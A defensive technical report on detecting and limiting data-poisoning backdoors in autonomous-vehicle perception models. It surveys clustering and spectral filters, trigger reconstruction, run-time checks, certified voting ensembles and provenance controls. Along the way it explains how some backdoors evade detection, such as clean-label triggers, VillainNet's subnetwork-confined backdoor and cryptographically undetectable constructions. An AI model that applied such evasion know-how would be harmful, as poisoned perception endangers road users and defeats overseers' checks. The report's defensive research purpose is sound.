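The distance d must be at least 7.7σ if 10% of the class is poisoned, 24.5σ if 1% is poisoned (as with 50 images among 5,000), and 245σ if 0.01% is poisoned. The method can also work below these values, but the trend is a problem for large fleets. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples, as the language-model experiments suggest, adding clean data does little to weaken the attack but makes the poison harder to find.

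Attackers can also poison data without using false labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers applied the spectral test to the class they had poisoned and used it to flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, the test found none of the poisoned images, and for one pair it found almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15, so for most pairs the poisoned images seem to have been more typical than the clean ones by this test's measure.

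These experiments all used classifiers, which give one answer per image. For an object detector, engineers would have to score each labelled box separately. This could expose a stop sign labelled with the wrong class. Deleting pedestrians' boxes is a common way to make a detector miss them, and the test would not catch this unless engineers also scored the unlabelled parts of the image.

### Clustering the activations

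A related method sorts the images of each class into two groups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, tested it on an attack much like the one with the yellow squares. They pasted a picture of a sticky note onto stop signs from driving videos and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The poisoned classifier labels these images as speed-limit signs because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the note, so the activations in its last hidden layer differ from those for real speed-limit signs.

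The method records the values of that layer (the activations) for every training image, groups them by label and compresses each image's activations to a few numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. In the experiments, which also covered handwritten digits and film reviews, this almost always separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

However, k-means returns two clusters even if a class contains no poison. Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to decide whether one of them is suspicious:

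- **Size.** A clean class tends to split into two roughly equal halves, while poison forms a small cluster.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how clearly the two clusters are separated. In these experiments, a score above 0.10–0.15 suggested poison.
- **Reclassification.** Engineers train a new model without the cluster and use it to classify the removed images. If more of them get some other class than get their own label, the cluster counts as poisoned.

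Reclassification would probably catch the 50 mislabelled stop signs, because a model trained without them should classify them as stop signs. But it would miss a clean-label attack. Speed-limit signs with yellow squares are still speed-limit signs, so the new model's predictions would match their labels.

K-means clustering may not separate small amounts of poison from clean data. The algorithm is designed to minimise the average squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Separating a share ε of the points at distance d from the rest lowers this average by ε(1 − ε)d², while cutting a bell-shaped class with standard deviation σ in half lowers it by about 0.64σ². Poison therefore has to lie about 2.7σ away to form a separate cluster when it makes up 10% of a class, and about 8σ away when it makes up 1%.

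Later tests were less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that poisoned and clean images do not separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Tran and colleagues' method did remove poison in tests that included single-pixel triggers, so the two methods may fail on different attacks. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), clean and backdoored sets had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the backdoored ones.

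The most useful part of Chen and colleagues' work for a fleet may be a simple aid for reviewers that shrinks all the images in a cluster and shows them side by side. A page of stop signs labelled "speed limit", each with the same sticky note, is hard to explain as careless labelling.

### Rare scenes look like poison

The spectral method removes the most unusual images from every class, poisoned or not. If engineers allow for 5% poison in a class of 5,000 pedestrian images, it deletes 375 images, which is 1.5 times the allowance. If the class includes 100 images of wheelchair users that took the fleet months to find, and these differ most from the average pedestrian image, the method could delete all 100. That would do the same damage as an attacker deleting them from storage.

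Clustering can also flag correctly labelled data as poison. A few racing trikes labelled "vehicle" form a small cluster, and a model trained without them might well classify them as cyclists. Under the reclassification rule, they would then count as poison.

Tran and colleagues tested whether mixed classes confuse their method for removing poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and poisoned it with cars, and the method removed every poisoned image. When they instead mislabelled pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained. These results are encouraging, but the pets were half cats and half dogs, so neither group was rare. A driving dataset contains many small groups of different sizes, and some may be further from the average than the poison is.

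Selecting clips for retraining probably makes poisoned data harder to detect. A data engine that keeps clips on which its models disagree collects mostly unusual images. The clean images therefore vary more, which raises σ in the condition above, so poisoned images must differ more from clean ones to be detected. Engineers could run the filter on the raw stream instead, but poisoned images make up a smaller share of it, which also makes them harder to detect.

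#### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose that a fleet's dataset holds 1,000,000 clips and 500 of them are poisoned. A detector finds 90% of the poisoned clips and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 450 of the 500 poisoned clips and 9,995 of the 999,500 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the poison rate, r the share of poisoned clips that the detector finds and f its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

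p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

A lower false-positive rate helps a great deal:

| False-positive rate | Poisoned clips flagged | Clean clips flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 450 | 100 | 82% |

A large company could manually review all 10,445 flagged clips in the first row, which would take one person about 87 hours at 30 seconds per clip. The reviewer can find the poisoned clips if their labels are false. If the labels are correct, the 450 poisoned clips look like ordinary road scenes, and the reviewer has to notice that they share a sticker while looking through 9,995 other clips. Deleting every flagged clip avoids this problem and removes only 1% of the data, but that 1% probably includes many of the rarest scenes.

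Combining two detectors would help if their mistakes were independent. If engineers then pulled only the clips that both flagged, they would pull 405 poisoned clips and about 100 clean ones, so 80% of the clips they pulled would be poisoned. But if both detectors respond to rarity, they will flag many of the same racing trikes, and the gain will be much smaller.

The calculation also leaves out the 50 poisoned clips that the first detector misses. Han and colleagues planted a backdoor in a lane-detection model with only 20 falsely labelled images, so a detector that finds 90% of poisoned clips may not stop an attack.

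### Reconstructing the trigger

Engineers can also examine the finished model instead of its training data. In trigger reconstruction (researchers call it trigger inversion), a program searches for a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different images. It needs only the model and a few clean images. For each possible target class t, the basic version looks for a mask m and a pattern δ that minimise

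loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·δ), t) + λ·size(m),

averaged over clean images x. The mask sets where the pattern covers the image. The first term is small when the model f answers "t", and the second favours small patterns. Almost any classifier will call a stop sign a speed limit if a large enough picture of a speed limit covers it. If one class needs only a tiny patch and the others need large ones, the model may have a backdoor.

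The largest tests come from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes competitions in which teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a collection that also included clean ones. Object detectors were much harder to search for backdoors than classifiers, because the search tool also has to choose which object to attack and which of the detector's many candidate boxes to change. Older tools took an average of 50 hours per model, but the rules allowed ten minutes.

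A tool called ODSCAN reduced the scanning time to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the few pairs of classes that an attacker is most likely to have linked. It places a patch near objects of the first class and adjusts the patch to make the detector assign their boxes to the second class. After a few steps, it continues only with the most promising boxes. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, its average accuracy at detecting backdoors was 94%, compared with 61% for tools adapted from those for image classifiers.

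These are the best results for finding backdoors in object detectors, but the test was easier than real use. If ODSCAN were wrong about 6% of both clean and backdoored models, and only one model in 100 had a backdoor, just 14% of the models it flagged would have one. A company could still investigate the flagged models, because it has far fewer models to check than clips.

A more serious problem is that clean models have weak spots too. Reese and colleagues report that some patches make a normally trained detector misjudge more than half of the objects. Attackers can also train a backdoored detector to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger, so a search for the trigger often finds an imperfect copy that works just 50–70% of the time. Because the success rates for clean and backdoored models can overlap, ODSCAN also compares how confident the detector is in its false boxes.

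Searching a model for a backdoor trigger also requires a guess about what kind of trigger it is. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, argue that earlier tools rely on assumptions that stop them from working on other kinds of triggers, and propose a search that covers several kinds. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a search that finds one attack's trigger may miss another's. A patch search suits stickers, but a trigger can also be a relation between objects, like the person with an umbrella in *CIS-BA*. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the paths of other cars as the trigger for a complete driving system, and no patch on a single image can reproduce those paths.

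A backdoor may be harder to find if its trigger works less reliably. In a TrojAI round on language models, four detection tools found every backdoor whose trigger worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst tool did no better than guessing. In another language task, the tools did almost as well on less reliable triggers. An attacker whose trigger is a sticker seen by thousands of cars might accept a low success rate if it made the backdoor harder to find.

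Comparing a model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models is faster and requires no images. But Reese and colleagues found that this comparison works best on small models with a good reference set, and much less well on large models.

TrojAI's competitions did not include lidar detectors. Parsons and Li mention *PointCRT*, which looks for poison in point clouds by checking how consistently a model withstands corrupted input, but it was made for classifiers. Trigger reconstruction would also struggle with Parsons and Li's attack, because they designed their trigger on an unpoisoned detector. Finding such trigger points in a suspect model would therefore not show that anyone had poisoned it.

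Segmentation models are no easier to protect. Zhang and colleagues tried six defences against the attack that made a model label cars as road, and none stopped it reliably.

### Checks while the model is running

A run-time check on the road has an advantage over all these methods because the attacker eventually has to show the trigger. STRIP, one of the best-known run-time checks, blends each incoming image with several clean ones and classifies the mixtures. For a normal sign, the predicted class varies with the image blended in. If the sign carries a strong trigger, the model still assigns most of the mixtures to the attacker's class.

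STRIP measures this with entropy, the same kind of uncertainty score that NVIDIA used to select images, but for more than two classes. Unusually low entropy suggests that the input contains a trigger.

This assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the image. A backdoor that works only on one class breaks that assumption, because mixing in other signs may stop it from working. The conditional attack by Zhang and colleagues, in which the trigger worked only on red cars, might also break it. Along with their attacks, Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, a run-time check for object detectors.

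Another TrojAI method, trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, learns to recognize triggered images from the network's internal activations. It compares the activations for each new image with those for 300 clean reference images. In a separate test, rejecting suspicious images left an attack success rate of 20% and reduced accuracy on clean images to 84% for backdoored models and 91% for clean ones. A version that corrected the activations instead of rejecting the image had an attack success rate of 7% and an accuracy of 96–98% on clean images.

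The method depends on good reference images. In another comparison, replacing them with images of a different kind raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy from about 97% to about 91%. This suggests that a fleet's reference set from one country might work poorly in another.

False alarms are also more disruptive on the road than in a data centre. With a camera running at ten frames per second, a check with a 1% false-positive rate would raise a false alarm about once every ten seconds. The car can't brake each time, and it can't ignore the objects in a rejected image. Recording the alarms for later review is more practical, though it would not prevent the first accident. Over time, a pattern that sets off the alarm in many cars should stand out from random errors.

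### VillainNet

The methods for checking a finished model assume there is one model to check, but some networks can change size while they run. A SuperNet is a single set of weights that contains many smaller networks, up to 10¹⁹ in one widely used design. A car might use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine.

In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in just one of these subnetworks. Ordinary poisoning can't confine a backdoor this way because the subnetworks share their weights. When the researchers trained a SuperNet with a trigger in 10% of the images, the trigger worked in every subnetwork they sampled, so a tester could have found the backdoor in any of them.

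VillainNet therefore changes the training procedure. At each step it trains the target subnetwork to give the attacker's answer on triggered images, and trains other subnetworks s to give the correct answer on the same images. The combined loss is

distance(s, target) × error of s on the correct labels + c × error of the target on the attacker's labels,

where c is a constant. Subnetworks that differ more from the target get a stronger push towards the correct answer. The researchers measured the difference in three ways, by computing cost, by structure and by the number of shared weights.

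Two SuperNets were tested on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. In the traffic-sign test, an attack targeting a medium-sized subnetwork succeeded 91% of the time in that subnetwork and about 4% of the time in the smallest and largest ones. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 95%.

To estimate how much testing it takes to find the backdoor, Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned SuperNet and counted those with an unusually high attack success rate. They concluded that a tester would have to check an average of 66 subnetworks instead of one, hence the reported 66-fold increase in verification work. Across the 12 experiments, the number ranged from about 15 to 250. A few large values raise the average, and the median is about 30.

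The figure may be far too low for a real tester, because the researchers measured success with their own trigger, which a tester doesn't have. In one experiment they counted 66 subnetworks as detectable, although the trigger worked on at most 8.5% of images in any of them. A tester who had to reconstruct the trigger would probably not find it in those subnetworks.

If a company's cars use only six of the 10¹⁹ subnetworks, the company needs to test only those six, because a backdoor in any other subnetwork would be useless to the attacker. Testing all six would take six times as much work as testing an ordinary model. The attack is a much greater problem if the software can select any subnetwork.

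The VillainNet experiments changed the outputs of image classifiers and did not involve a vehicle, although Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the attack as giving attackers control of the vehicle. VillainNet is also a model-supply attack rather than fleet-data poisoning, because the attacker has to supply the pre-trained SuperNet, work at the company or break into its training servers. An attacker who can only alter what the fleet records would be limited to ordinary poisoning, which spreads the backdoor to every subnetwork in a SuperNet.

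### What the proofs of undetectability cover

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published the best-known results in 2022, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and then wants to check it.

One way to hide a backdoor uses digital signatures. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and adds a signature check to the model. Ordinary inputs fail the check, and the model processes them normally. To activate the backdoor, the trainer slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature. Nobody else can produce one without breaking the signature scheme, so a customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. A customer who can also inspect the model's internals might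 notice the signature check.

The backdoor in the second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who can see all the weights, but only in certain simple networks that start from random weights. The trainer tampers with the random numbers and otherwise trains the model honestly. To distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

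In both cases the attacker trains the model. A fleet attacker doesn't choose the company's random numbers or add components to its network, and must leave poisoned clips in a dataset the company can search. The proofs therefore don't show that poisoned fleet data is undetectable. The signature backdoor would also be hard to activate with a sticker, because a camera would have to reproduce the exact pixel values that encode the signature.

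The proofs matter more for downloaded models. If a supplier could have used such a construction, a clean scan is little evidence that the model has no backdoor, however good the scanner is. The customer has to trust the supplier, train the model again, or change it enough to destroy any backdoor without first finding it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that this last approach can be practical, but still consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

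### Telling an attack from an accident

A pattern that makes a model misread stop signs does not necessarily mean that someone attacked the model, because models can also develop such weaknesses by learning shortcuts from ordinary data. The TrojAI teams found many of these "natural Trojans", which an attacker can exploit in the same way as a planted backdoor.

Where the errors occur gives some indication of their cause. The checks in this table are inferred from how each cause works, not from experiments.

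| Possible cause | Where the errors should occur | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling fault | In clips from one annotator, one set of instructions or one version of the labelling model | The errors remain after people relabel the clips and engineers retrain |
| Sensor fault | In clips from one car, camera type or production batch | Other cars record the same scene and the model makes the same error |
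| Natural drift | In many places, growing slowly, perhaps after the introduction of a new sign | The new model also fails on old recordings that its predecessor read correctly |
| Natural shortcut | Wherever some common feature appears | The errors disappear after engineers remove a few unusual clips and retrain |
| Poisoning | On one pattern, with training clips from a few places, devices or accounts | The errors remain after engineers remove every clip with the pattern and retrain from scratch |

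The last row describes the most informative test. Engineers train two models in the same way, one with the suspicious clips and one without, and repeat this several times to allow for chance. They then test both models on stop signs with the yellow square. If the first misreads 170 of 200 and the second only four, the clips caused the error. Training a large production model several times is expensive, but a smaller one may be enough for a first answer.

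It helps to know what the trigger pattern is, but reconstructed triggers often look like coloured noise. One TrojAI team built a tool that writes a short description of the reconstructed pattern and then uses an image generator to make it clearer. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify the results from a list of eight options. The share who answered correctly was 92% for a clownfish, 82% for a smiley face, 17% for a strawberry and 3% for an apple. The tool also misdescribed one trigger, the texture of a jaguar's coat, as a dog standing in the grass with a toy, so engineers who searched their data for dogs would have found nothing useful.

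Even a successful retraining test does not show whether anyone meant to poison the data. Yellow squares in the training images, for example, might come from an advertising campaign that the fleet happened to film, or from a run-time attack that also fooled the labelling model. To tell these cases apart, investigators need evidence from outside the images, such as who changed a label or whether hundreds of clips came from one device, though they may not be able to identify the device if the clips are anonymous.

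## Engineering controls that limit the damage

Investigators can find out who changed a label or which device sent a clip only if the company recorded this at the time. Good records prevent few attacks on their own, but several other controls depend on them.

### Before training

#### Signatures and provenance

A car can sign its recordings with a secret key stored in a security chip. Its software computes a hash of each clip, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The chip signs this hash together with the time and a counter that rises by one with every clip, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key. The server rejects an edited clip because its hash no longer matches the signed one, a clip from a scripted vehicle because the vehicle has no valid key, and a replayed clip because it repeats an old counter value.

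How well signing protects against forged clips depends on where the key is stored. If the car's main computer prepares the clip, an owner who controls that computer can get the chip to sign a forgery. If the key is inside the camera, the owner has to hold a screen in front of the lens to fake a clip. In both cases, the signature proves only which device produced the file, so footage of a stop sign with a sticker on it still gets a valid signature.

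Blurring faces and compressing videos are ordinary processing steps, but they change a file's hash and so break its signature. Each program therefore has to sign its own output and record the hash of its input, so that an auditor can trace a training image back to the camera. A full provenance log also lists what triggered the recording, the labelling model's version, the annotator's account and every dataset that used the clip. If nobody can edit the log afterwards, it also reveals deletions, because someone who removed all the clips of wheelchair users, for example, would leave log entries without files.

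Dede and colleagues recommend strict, continuous checks that nobody has maliciously altered the data used in development and production. Signatures do this well for data that was sound when signed. Their main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a permanent key identifies a car and Tesla promised its customers anonymous clips. Temporary pseudonyms, like those in FedTrident, would let a server count one car's clips for a few weeks without revealing the owner.

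#### Limits per vehicle, place and period

A company can limit how many clips it accepts from one car, one place or one week. A limit per car stops a single hacked car from supplying several hundred images, but only if uploads carry cryptographic signatures that prevent the attacker from faking additional cars. A limit per place is meant to restrict how many clips can come from a street that an attacker has altered.

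Limiting the number of images from each location reduces the number of poisoned images more reliably than their share. In Patel and colleagues' simulated town, three of the 37 traffic lights with billboards supplied about 3,000 of 37,000 images. A limit of 20 images per light would leave 60 poisoned images out of 740, which is still 8%. The share would fall only if the attacked lights had supplied more images than the others, for example because the server had ordered nearby cars to film something unusual there. The lower count may still help, because backdoors seem to depend more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. But Han and colleagues needed only 20 images to plant a backdoor in a lane detector.

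Limits also discard legitimate data. If a new type of tram runs in only one city, a limit on clips per place discards most of the clips that show it. A limit per period may also not stop an attacker who adds only ten images per round.

#### Comparing sensors and maps

Software can check whether a clip's camera images, lidar points and map data agree. This would catch a false car in the lidar data when the road is empty. It would also catch a sign labelled "80" where the map has a limit of 30, so it offers some protection when a sticker misleads the labelling model.

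Comparing sensors against each other misses any attack that produces consistent readings across all of them. The frustum attack evades this check by placing false points behind or in front of a real object. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hides pedestrians from ordinary and infrared cameras at once. A billboard also passes the check because it is a real object, so the sensors' readings agree.

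Maps go out of date, and many mismatches between clips and the map will come from new road layouts, which the fleet is supposed to record. Having a person review these clips is safer than deleting them. If the company builds its map from the same recordings, the map may contain the same error.

#### Second labels and planted errors

In independent relabelling, a second person labels a sample of the data without seeing the first label. If that person works for a different contractor, an attacker needs access to both companies.

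Reviewers can find mislabelled images with far fewer checks if they sample within the affected label class. They would have to check about 60,000 labels at random for a 95% chance of finding one of the 50 mislabelled stop signs among a million images. But all 50 are labelled "speed limit". If the dataset has about 5,000 images with that label, 1% of them are mislabelled, and 300 checks give the same 95% chance. At the seven seconds per box that Griffin and colleagues estimated, 300 checks take 35 minutes. A reviewer may still mistake the one false label for carelessness, so after a confirmed error, reviewers should check more labels from the same annotator and class.

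Companies can estimate how many labeling errors their reviewers catch by planting known errors in the review queue. If reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, their catch rate for that kind of error is about 75%, plus or minus six percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real attacks. Reviewers who spot wrong classes may still overlook missing boxes, so companies need to measure the rate for each kind of error separately. They also have to remove every planted error after the test to keep it out of the training data.

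Neither kind of audit helps against a clean-label attack, because the second annotator will give the same correct label.

### Submodels that vote

Some poison will get past these checks. Partition-based defences limit how much of the model it can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the best-known version:

1. A hash function assigns each training image to one of k groups. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder as the group number.
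2. Engineers train k submodels, each on one group only.
3. Every submodel votes on the class of a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Suppose that 38 of 50 submodels vote "stop sign", ten vote "speed limit" and two vote for other classes. Each added image is used to train only one submodel, so at worst it moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and cuts the lead of 28 by two. Fourteen poisoned images could therefore tie the vote at 24 to 24. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the result stays the same with up to 14 poisoned images if "stop sign" has the lower number, and with up to 13 otherwise.

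In general, let c be the winning class and n_c its number of votes. The answer cannot change if the number of poisoned samples is at most

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋.

The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class c′ has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example, ρ is (38 − 10)/2 = 14 or (38 − 11)/2 = 13.5, rounded down to 13.

Adding or deleting an image counts as one poisoned sample, but altering one counts as two, because its new pixel values may move it to another group. A bound of 14 therefore covers only seven altered images. Training must also be repeatable, since otherwise a submodel's vote could change without any attack. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each group's images and fixing the random seeds.

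The bound holds whatever the attacker puts in the images or labels, and it covers backdoors. It also applies to a system already trained on possibly poisoned data. If such a system votes 38 to 10, removing up to 13 or 14 poisoned additions would not have changed the answer. A car could in principle compute this margin for every sign it passes and treat close votes with caution.

#### The price in accuracy and computing time

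Each submodel learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the largest number of poisoned samples at which at least half of the test images were still certain to be classified correctly.

| What the attacker can change | Submodels | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one submodel | Poisoned samples |
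|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
| Anything | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.09% | 96.35% | 25 |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.80% | 83.60% | 176 |

Each submodel had about 18 images per type of sign when there were 50 submodels, but only nine when there were 100. Nine images were too few, and both the accuracy and the guarantee shrank.

The lower rows use a variant for attackers who can change only labels. All the submodels share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels are divided among them. This variant suits the threat from a labelling contractor and loses much less accuracy, but it offers no guarantee if somebody has altered the images.

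k submodels can never guarantee more than k/2 poisoned samples. Surviving 50 mislabelled stop signs would take at least 100 submodels that all agree. A large fleet can afford more submodels than a small dataset, because every group still gets plenty of images.

Aggregation defenses, which combine the predictions of many submodels, can be slow to run. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made the submodels narrower as their number grew. On 1.28 million small photographs, training 16 submodels took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14. This delay matters more than the training time because a car has to process every frame in a fraction of a second. An ensemble might be more practical as a labelling model in the data centre, though the car's own model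 would not inherit the ensemble's guarantee against poisoning.

#### Grouping by place, vehicle or month

A bound of 14 images is little use against a sticker that the fleet films hundreds of times. However, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to linked data, as long as no sample's group depends on the content of another sample. Engineers could therefore put all clips from one junction into the same group instead of assigning images individually. The result of a 38-to-10 vote would then stay the same with 13 or 14 altered junctions, however many clips each one supplied.

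Grouping clips by location would work only if attackers couldn't falsify the recorded location. It also wouldn't contain a hacked car that uploads forged clips from many junctions, since those clips would spread across many groups. Grouping by car would keep them in one group, but then an altered sign would poison the group of every car that passes it. None of these studies tested either scheme on fleet data.

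In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained one submodel on each month's news headlines and let the latest 24 submodels vote on the category of new ones. For a sizeable share of the headlines, no attack that began within the previous 8–11 months could have changed the predicted category, even with unlimited poisoned data. The method adds little training, because a company that retrains every month needs only one new submodel each time. It assumes that attackers can't backdate their data, so a fleet operator should date each clip by when it reached the server.

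The older submodels outvote those trained on recently poisoned data, but they could also outvote the newest submodels on a road sign that has just been introduced. With 24 monthly submodels, a fleet's system might take up to a year to recognise the new sign reliably.

#### Other guarantees, and object detectors

The voting bound is conservative because it assumes that one false label can always flip a submodel's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each submodel can withstand. With this calculation, ten submodels on CIFAR-10 were guaranteed to withstand up to 26.5% more false labels for the median test image than 1,000 submodels were under the usual bound. Using fewer submodels would avoid much of the computation, but the exact calculation applies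 only to label changes and to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, left the model and its training unchanged but calculated, at every training step, the range of values that poisoned samples could have given each weight. In one test, they fine-tuned the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles from camera images and bounded its error, assuming that up to 300 steering angles per batch were slightly wrong. But these ranges widen with every step, so useful bounds often require larger batches or less training than usual. In a comparison on handwritten digits, the method never did better than voting.

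None of these guarantees covers an object detector. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows for an attacker who changes images, labels and the test input together, but it too is for classification. A detector returns a list of boxes, so before the submodels could vote, software would have to decide which of their boxes belong to the same object.

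Parts of the problem look easier. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) covers models that predict numbers, so its method might suit box coordinates. For segmentation, *MMCert* (2024) treats every pixel as a separate classification, though its guarantee covers run-time attacks, not poisoning. Engineers could similarly have each submodel classify each square metre of road as occupied or empty, then apply the voting bound to the results. Small differences in predicted position would split the votes at the edges of objects, so the guarantee might be weakest for narrow objects such as pedestrians.

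### Before release

#### Covering and swapping cues

Changing the test images can expose a traffic-light classifier that relies on a billboard instead of the lamp. With the simplified classifier from the section on altered scenes, removing the billboard's picture does not expose this reliance. Swapping the picture does, because it causes errors, but engineers would have to suspect the billboard before trying it.

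Covering the lamp works better. This leaves only the picture's signal, so s = w₂x₂ = 4w₁y and the classifier still answers correctly when it should be guessing. Engineers only need to know where the traffic light is, and they can run the test on ordinary test images from that town, in which the pictures still match the lamps. Some correct answers are normal, since cars waiting at a junction also suggest a red light. A sharp rise in accuracy compared with the previous model, or at only a few junctions, would need an explanation.

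The test fails for a yellow square on the sign itself, because covering the sign covers the square too. Engineers could instead cut pieces out of speed-limit signs and paste them onto stop signs. If 1% of the speed-limit images have a yellow square, at most one piece in a hundred would contain the square, so a single error could look like chance.

#### Old models, separate test data and staged release

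Engineers can run the new model and its predecessor on the same recordings to see where they disagree. Breaking the results down by place reveals local problems much more clearly than an average does. Swapped pictures at three junctions in Patel and colleagues' town would barely lower the overall accuracy, but the results for those junctions would differ noticeably between the models. The difference appears only while the trigger is active, so engineers would find nothing if an attacker kept the pictures matched to the lamps until after the release. The comparison also fails if the old model has the same backdoor.

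A protected test set prevents false labels in the training data from also counting as correct in the test. The company can record this set with its own cars, on routes that outsiders can't predict, and have it labelled by people who have no access to the training set. This costs money, and the set needs regular additions to stay relevant. The set probably won't contain a backdoor's trigger, so a model with a backdoor could still pass the test.

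Data used to set confidence thresholds needs the same protection. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers classifiers that return several possible classes when their confidence is low. A separate calibration set determines how many classes they return, so an attacker can target that set instead of the training data. The proposed defence splits the training and calibration data into groups and limits the influence of each group.

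In a staged release, a small part of the fleet gets the new model first. If 1,000 cars drive 30 miles a day for two weeks, they cover 420,000 miles. An error that occurs once every 100,000 miles would appear about four times. A backdoor would not appear at all if the attacker waits for the full release to trigger it. Meanwhile, the rest of the fleet drives for two more weeks with faults that the new model may have fixed.

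### On the road

Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks every planned path. Waymo says the structured output of its main model, such as objects and road elements, makes this kind of validation possible. The same model also produces signals for checking the path. The layer may therefore have no perception of its own, but Waymo doesn't say whether it does.

If the perception model's output is correct, the layer that checks planned paths can reject one that leaves the road or hits a listed object. But if a backdoor has removed a pedestrian from the object list, the layer treats a path through that pedestrian as clear, and if the model reports a red light as green, it treats driving on as legal.

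A check that doesn't need to recognise objects would do better in the first case. Simple geometric rules can detect lidar points above the road ahead, whether or not a neural network classifies them as a pedestrian. These rules aren't trained on fleet data, so poisoned clips can't affect them. They would probably make the car brake for some harmless things, such as steam or a plastic bag, and they can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

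Extra sensors add less protection if a single network combines their data, because false boxes in its training labels can teach it the same error for all of them. Redundancy works better if each sensor has its own model, trained on separately labelled data. If their errors were independent, two models that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Training both on the same poisoned clips removes that independence. Separate models need more computing power in the car and roughly twice the labelling.

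### After an attack

#### Rollback and tracing

The quickest response to poisoning is to return the fleet to an earlier model. But the previous version may be poisoned too, particularly if the attacker added a few clips in every retraining round. The safe choice is the last version trained before the first poisoned clip arrived, which engineers can identify and restore only if they have kept the clips' arrival dates and the old models. Going back to that version also discards everything the model has learned since, possibly including fixes for dangerous errors.

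Engineers also have to find the other models that the clip has affected. They may have used it to train a labelling model, whose labels then trained the car's model, or a teacher model, whose student never processed the clip. Waymo derives its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one foundation model, so engineers would have to check all three if that model's training data contained a poisoned clip. Dede and colleagues recommend that the industry prepare response plans for attacks on AI and practise them in simulated incidents.

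#### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining from scratch works only if engineers have found all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training images in standard datasets with a small white patch and a false label. Even when they removed 80% of the poisoned images and retrained, the harmful effect remained. In CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 100 poisoned images would be left, more than many of the attacks described earlier needed. Engineers who find some poisoned clips should therefore use them to search for the rest before spending money on retraining.

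Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular samples by adjusting the finished model, which takes much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned samples, which a company would rarely have. No method removed the effects of every type of attack, and the researchers concluded that unlearning currently offers little advantage over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) also found that results vary greatly with the type of attack.

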